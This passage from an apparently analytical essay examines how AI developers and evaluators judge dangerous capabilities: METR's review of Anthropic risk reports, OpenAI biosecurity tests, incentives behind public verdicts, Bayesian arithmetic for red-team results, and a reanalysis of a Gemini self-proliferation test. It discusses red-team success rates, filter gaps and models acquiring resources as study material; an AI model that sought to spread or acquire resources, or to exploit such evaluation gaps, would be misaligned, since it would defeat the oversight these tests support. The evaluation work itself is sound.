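Some of this has improved, as Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and outside reviewers sometimes disagree with them in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and leading framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen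 only the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own later tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

Readers can also easily miss the scope of such a verdict. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that it covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes long extracts from OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2. The report shows that the old problem persists. In one test, the model had to run weeks of simulated laboratory work by itself, and OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result. Admitting this is more candid than setting a threshold without explaining it, but the test can't support a verdict either way without one.

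In another test, two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards, following instructions to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as a beginner might. OpenAI published their verdict that the model "struggles" to combine known concepts creatively, but withheld the details because they could be dangerous. The verdict therefore offers some reassurance about beginners but very little about skilled attackers, who would ask better questions.

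Companies have also loosened some of their commitments, as the audit had already found. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a prominent case, in which Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. The change may have made Anthropic's verdicts more honest. When crossing a threshold means halting the business, the people who decide whether the company has crossed it have a strong reason to say no. A flexible policy weakens that reason, but it also reduces the protection that the verdict provides.

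### Who gains from which answer

Nobody involved has a stake in only one direction.

| Party | May gain from alarm | May gain from reassurance | Evidence that this affected a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Looks more advanced to customers and investors | Fewer restrictions and faster releases | Its August wording was more reassuring than its private estimate; the motive is unknown |
| Evaluator | Attention and more work | Continued access | None in METR's work for Anthropic, where it published disagreements |
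| Funder | Support for its cause, if it fears AI | Protection for its investment, if it belongs to the industry | None in these cases |
| Government | Larger security budgets | Investment and economic growth | None in these cases |

A developer can serve either interest through its choice of what to measure, without stating anything false. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Two months later, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In informal polls in October, its staff said AI made them about 12 times faster.

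These figures are compatible. Cotra reasons that AI speeds up the search for better training methods but not the growth of computing power, so the search has to go perhaps 2 to 3 times faster to double overall progress. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to that search, finding improvements *k* times as fast takes *k*² times as much labour, so doubling overall progress takes 4 to 9 times as much. She adds that this multiple will rise as the easy improvements run out, perhaps to 10. A company could quote the 12 to impress investors or the 2 to calm regulators.

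In its filing for investors, Anthropic warns that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). A cynic might call this advertising, while Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) accuses the same document of "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so 90 pages of them, whatever their tone, are weak evidence for either view.

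Anthropic's IPO filing warns that the company's views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The warning shows that the company has an incentive to play down danger and knows it, but not that this incentive changed any rating.

The effect of competition is better documented, though the evidence concerns policy rather than a verdict. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

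Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's reports are not mere public relations. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report raised the company's rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological filters that had lasted eleven months. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because this one revealed alarming things that the company did not have to disclose. METR's November result is also more credible because its team, he reports, had not expected substantial acceleration, whereas Team B's members found what they had believed all along.

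So far, researchers have only one clear pair of private and public versions of the same verdict. With many such pairs, they could measure the effect of incentives by counting how often the public version was more reassuring.

### Whether precaution repeats Team B's error

A critic could object that precautionary classification repeats Team B's method. The panel had to find out "whether a good case could be made" for a greater threat, and such a case can nearly always be made. Asking whether danger can be ruled out is just as one-sided, because it almost never can be for a capable model.

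The objection gets stronger as models become too capable for the tests to measure. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have reached their ceiling. If every new model gets full marks, the test can't show that even a harmless one is safe, so a developer who relied on it would classify every later model as dangerous. The developer would have no result left that could reassure it, just as no evidence could reassure Team B about the undetected submarine-hunting system.

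Defenders of precaution reply that a worst-case bound is legitimate if the developer labels it as one and will revise it. Team B did neither. The Opus 4 decision was much better on both counts, since Anthropic said that it had not found the model to be over the threshold and that it might relax the safeguards. But the defense depends on the promise to revise, which means little unless the developer names the result that would lead it to do so.

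An AI company's precautions are also easier to undo than an arms buildup. A company can switch off a filter in a day, but a government that has built a missile to meet an imaginary threat has already spent the money, and its rival may have built one in response. But a frightening rating could start a similar race if competitors took it as proof that the leader was far ahead. Whether a precaution is justified depends on how likely the danger is and how much worse it would be to miss it than to raise a false alarm.

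A label such as "not ruled out" does not give a probability, so a developer should publish its best estimate next to the bound. In August, Anthropic had an estimate for its research speed of just below two, with a plausible chance of being higher. It could have included that estimate in the public report without revealing how it reached the figure.

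## How to calibrate a result

A test result should change a threat estimate, not replace it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that evaluators still have little guidance on how to use their results to estimate risk. The basic arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Statisticians call this starting estimate the prior. The evaluators then run a test that flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 50 per cent of harmless ones, and it flags the new model.

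If 10 per cent of models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and half of harmless ones, then among 1,000 models it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 450 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 540 flagged models would be dangerous, so a flag should raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to about 17 per cent. Someone who knows only that the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models could easily put that chance at 90 per cent.

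Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. The odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 90/50, or 1.8, so the new odds are 1.8 to 9, or 1 to 5.

| Alarms if dangerous | Alarms if harmless | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |

For the test in the top row, the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence than an alarm, because it divides the odds by 5, while an alarm multiplies them by only 1.8. The test in the middle row is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the estimate stays at 10 per cent whatever the result.

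Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects that this rate corresponds only to the left-hand column. A team that can break 90 per cent of all models, safe or unsafe, has a high success rate but learns nothing by breaking one more. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, recommends also running the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability, to measure how often the test detects that ability. Developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is harmless.

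### Counting attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of independent attempts. A team that tries once has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, while a team that tries 60 times has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of seeing at least one success. The two teams would probably publish opposite verdicts on the same model, even though both reported their results accurately.

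If all 60 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. One upper bound is the success rate at which all 60 attempts would fail 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives about 4.9 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper 95% bound on the success rate | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
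|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 94% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

The last two rows match the sizes of two test sets that Kaur examined. Each bound holds only for the model, prompts, tools and budget used in the test.

Even a low bound on the failure rate may be too high for a model with many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely in a small test and then reveal dangerous information among billions of requests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests would pass a test of 2,100 prompts 98 per cent of the time, but would give about 10,000 harmful answers in a billion requests. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then forecast the risk for larger numbers of prompts from how the highest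 of these probabilities grow as prompts are added. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, which would extend a test of 2,100 prompts to about two million, still far short of a billion.

The bounds also assume that attempts are independent, but rewordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts in families of 25, with even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts. An expert who spends a day asking a model a hundred questions, each based on the last answer, has made one attempt.

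Published figures often leave out the numbers needed for these calculations. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact number of tests. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive answers, so the rate that matters to them is the share of answers that were harmful, which is unknown.

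A single harmful answer can be reassuring. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model's harm rate is 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, and they find one harmful answer in 520. They should have expected about five at the higher rate and two or three at the lower, so the result favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. But if they want to know whether the model can do something at all, one success that others can reproduce is enough to show that it can.

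### When more attempts stop helping

Bayes' rule also shows how much doubts about the set-up matter. Suppose the prior is again 10 per cent, a dangerous model would succeed in 5 per cent of attempts, and a harmless one would never succeed. One failure lowers the estimated probability that the model is dangerous to 9.5 per cent, and 60 failures lower it to 0.5 per cent.

Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the test could not have detected a success, perhaps because the software cut off the model's answers. Sixty failures then lower the estimate only to 2.6 per cent, and no number of further failures can bring it below 2.2 per cent. If the chance of a faulty test is one in two, the estimate can never fall below 5.3 per cent. At that point, spending an afternoon testing the software with a model known to be capable is more useful than making another thousand attempts.

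### Separating the estimate from the decision

Suppose a needless precaution does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 20. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected harm is 1 × (1 − *p*) from taking the precaution and 20 × *p* from not taking it. The two are equal when *p* is 1/21, so it is better to take the precaution when the probability of danger is above about 4.8 per cent.

In the worked example, the developer should take the precaution after an alarm, when the estimated probability that the model is harmful is 17 per cent, and can skip it after no alarm, when the estimate is 2 per cent. A worthless test leaves the estimate at 10 per cent, which is still high enough to justify the precaution. The developer can therefore say that the model is probably harmless and restrict it anyway, without inflating the estimate to justify the restriction.

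Inflating a risk estimate does harm because other people weigh missed dangers and needless precautions differently. Someone for whom a missed danger is only four times as bad as a needless precaution should act only if the probability of danger is above 20 per cent. That person needs the figure of 17 per cent, and a developer who rounded it up to "likely" would mislead them.

One objection is that this method can justify anything. If the loss from a missed danger is a million times the loss from a precaution, acting is justified at a probability of one in a million, and no test can show that the risk is lower than that. This is a weakness when people choose their estimates of these losses to suit their conclusion. They should therefore state their estimates, include all the losses the precaution causes, and allow for how well it works. If the precaution prevents only half the harm, the threshold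 in the example rises from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent.

How much testing is enough also depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks it is 100 times worse and who starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To distinguish a harm rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the number rises to 92,097.

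### Panels whose members disagree

Correct arithmetic does not help much if the evaluators' prior or reading of the evidence is biased. The Senate committee that reviewed Team B recommended more representative panels, and psychologists have tested a similar approach.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which 135 groups of three people tried to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each member received only part of the information, and each part was misleading on its own, so the group could identify the best candidate only by combining the parts.

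| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and at least one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and they mentioned more of the available facts. It made no difference whether one member dissented or all three held different views.

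The benefit of disagreement alone, when nobody starts out right, is the least certain of these findings. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent only just reached statistical significance. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also describe a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, in which 12 per cent of divided groups found the best answer, compared with 24 per cent of united ones. Schulz-Hardt's team consider their own test sounder because they controlled people's opinions more directly.

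The gain would probably be smaller in a competitive analysis. In the experiment, disagreement helped people share facts that the others lacked. Team B and the CIA already had the same evidence but disagreed about what it meant. A mixed panel could still have challenged assumptions, but it would have had fewer unshared facts to uncover.

### Devil's advocates

An organisation that can't find a real dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured view. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared this method in a laboratory with expert advice and with dialectical inquiry, a debate between two opposed plans. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups using either other method.

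Real disagreement seems to work better still. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and some did not, and some used a devil's advocate. Real differences of opinion did more than the devil's advocate to stop people looking mainly for information that supported their group's preference. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate, and the sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of them.

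An appointed critic is therefore a reasonable second choice. But these experiments measured how people searched for information and how good their solutions were, and a group can improve at both without giving better-calibrated probabilities.

### Structured techniques

Intelligence agencies have relied more on written procedures, such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which sets out explanations and evidence in a grid. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, were trained in ACH for half a day and told to use it. The others worked however they liked.

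The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 of the man's traits, and how common each trait was in each tribe. The Dengo were the largest tribe, with 45 per cent of the population, and the Conda made up 30 per cent. But the man's traits fitted the Conda about 2.2 times as well as the Dengo, so Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he was Conda and a 31 per cent chance that he was Dengo.

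| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

ACH helped analysts think about the likelihood ratio but seems to have led them to neglect the prior, which its grid does not include. Guessing would have identified the right tribe 25 per cent of the time, so neither group did well.

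With so few analysts, the result is compatible with ACH raising the share of correct answers by up to 29 percentage points or lowering it by up to 24, so it doesn't prove that the technique is useless. Because only 5 of the 25 trained analysts combined the evidence as ACH prescribes, the experiment tested the method as people use it rather than as it was designed.

The few other experiments have had mixed results. Dhami and colleagues describe one from 2008 with 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those without experience of analysis. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) wrote in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that such techniques had received little systematic evaluation. According to an online summary of their report, a study from 2000 found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts'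 accuracy in one of two experiments. An agency that wants to keep the grid could add a row at the top for the prior and test whether that helps.

### Recorded and scored forecasts

If evaluators write down what they expect before a test, nobody can later claim to have known the answer all along. An essay published by METR calls such predictions a very useful reference point. In the laboratory trial with novices, the recorded forecasts revealed how far most forecasters had overestimated AI's help, though this does not show that recording forecasts prevents such errors.

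Scoring can show over time whose forecasts deserve trust. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, and lower is better. It takes about 70 forecasts of 10 per cent to tell reliably whether a forecaster's events happen 10 or 20 per cent of the time.

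Catastrophes are too rare to score forecasts against, so evaluators can score forecasts of the next model's test results instead, although accuracy on those may not carry over to catastrophes. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that intelligence agencies should combine forecasting with red-team analysis and structured techniques, and explains how the methods could fit together.

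### Free red teams and a log of interventions

The evidence for giving red teams more freedom comes from particular exercises, not controlled experiments. The clearest example is Millennium Challenge, where Red's unscripted opening attack revealed more than the scripted play that followed. But evaluators can't always give red teams complete freedom, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

A log of interventions takes fewer resources and has fewer drawbacks. CSET advises readers to treat a red team's findings as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, and a log records those conditions. Organisers should record what they changed, when and why, and whether each change probably made the threat look larger or smaller. Van Riper's memo contained much of this information for Millennium Challenge, but the Pentagon kept it secret for over twenty years, so a log also needs a rule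 about who may read it.

### Three numbers instead of one

Reporting a lower bound, a best estimate and an upper bound stops readers from mistaking a worst case for a forecast. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to produce these numbers. Analysts first estimate the risk from attackers with little or no help from AI. Experts then give ranges for how a model's benchmark scores would change each factor in that estimate, such as the number of attackers or their chance of success at each step. A computer draws thousands of combinations of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of the total risk, from which analysts can read all three numbers.

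The method makes each assumption visible. However, the distribution can be no more accurate than the experts' judgement of how benchmark scores relate to real attacks, and few experiments have tested that relationship.

### A model summary

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a test that shows how much a bare result can leave out. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether two early Gemini models could complete tasks that might help an AI system spread or acquire resources. They split one task into four milestones, placed each model at the start of each milestone, and let it try ten times. Both models failed every time. The researchers reported an upper bound of 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in a single run.

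An agent acting freely could keep trying, and its chances would then depend on how much progress it loses with each failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four in total. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated that the same record supports a claim that the risk is at most 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts in the first case, but only 10 in the second.

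A summary of this test could look as follows. An attempt means one try at one milestone.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Could Gemini 1.0 Pro or Ultra complete this task within 100 attempts? |
| Result | No success in 10 attempts at any of the 4 milestones, for either model |
| Risk if a failure erases all progress | Lower bound 0%, best estimate 0.5%, upper bound 3.6% |
| Risk if the model keeps its progress | Lower bound 0%, best estimate about 50%, upper bound nearly 100% |
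| Interventions | Testers placed the model at the start of each milestone but did not guide it (may push the estimate either way) |
| Not covered | Other routes to the goal, better tools, newer models |
| Still needed | The same test on a model known to be capable; a reviewer who expects the opposite result; a recorded forecast for the next model |

The estimates use the testers' own prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before the test. After ten failures, this gives an average success rate of 1 in 12 for each milestone, and about 1 in 20,700 for all four in a row. This prior is more cautious than the method of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, so its upper bounds are higher. It also gave a lot of weight to high success rates for models this weak, and ten failures are too few to outweigh that, so the best estimate reaches 50 per cent if the model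 keeps its progress. An evaluator with good reason to expect failure should choose a prior that favours lower success rates and explain why.

Suppose that completing the task were itself dangerous, and that missing the danger would be 20 times as bad as taking a needless precaution. If failures erase all progress, even the upper bound of 3.6 per cent is below the 4.8 per cent threshold, and the developer could do without the precaution. If the model keeps its progress, the best estimate is about ten times the threshold. The developer should therefore have testers watch a few complete runs to see how much progress the model keeps after a failure.
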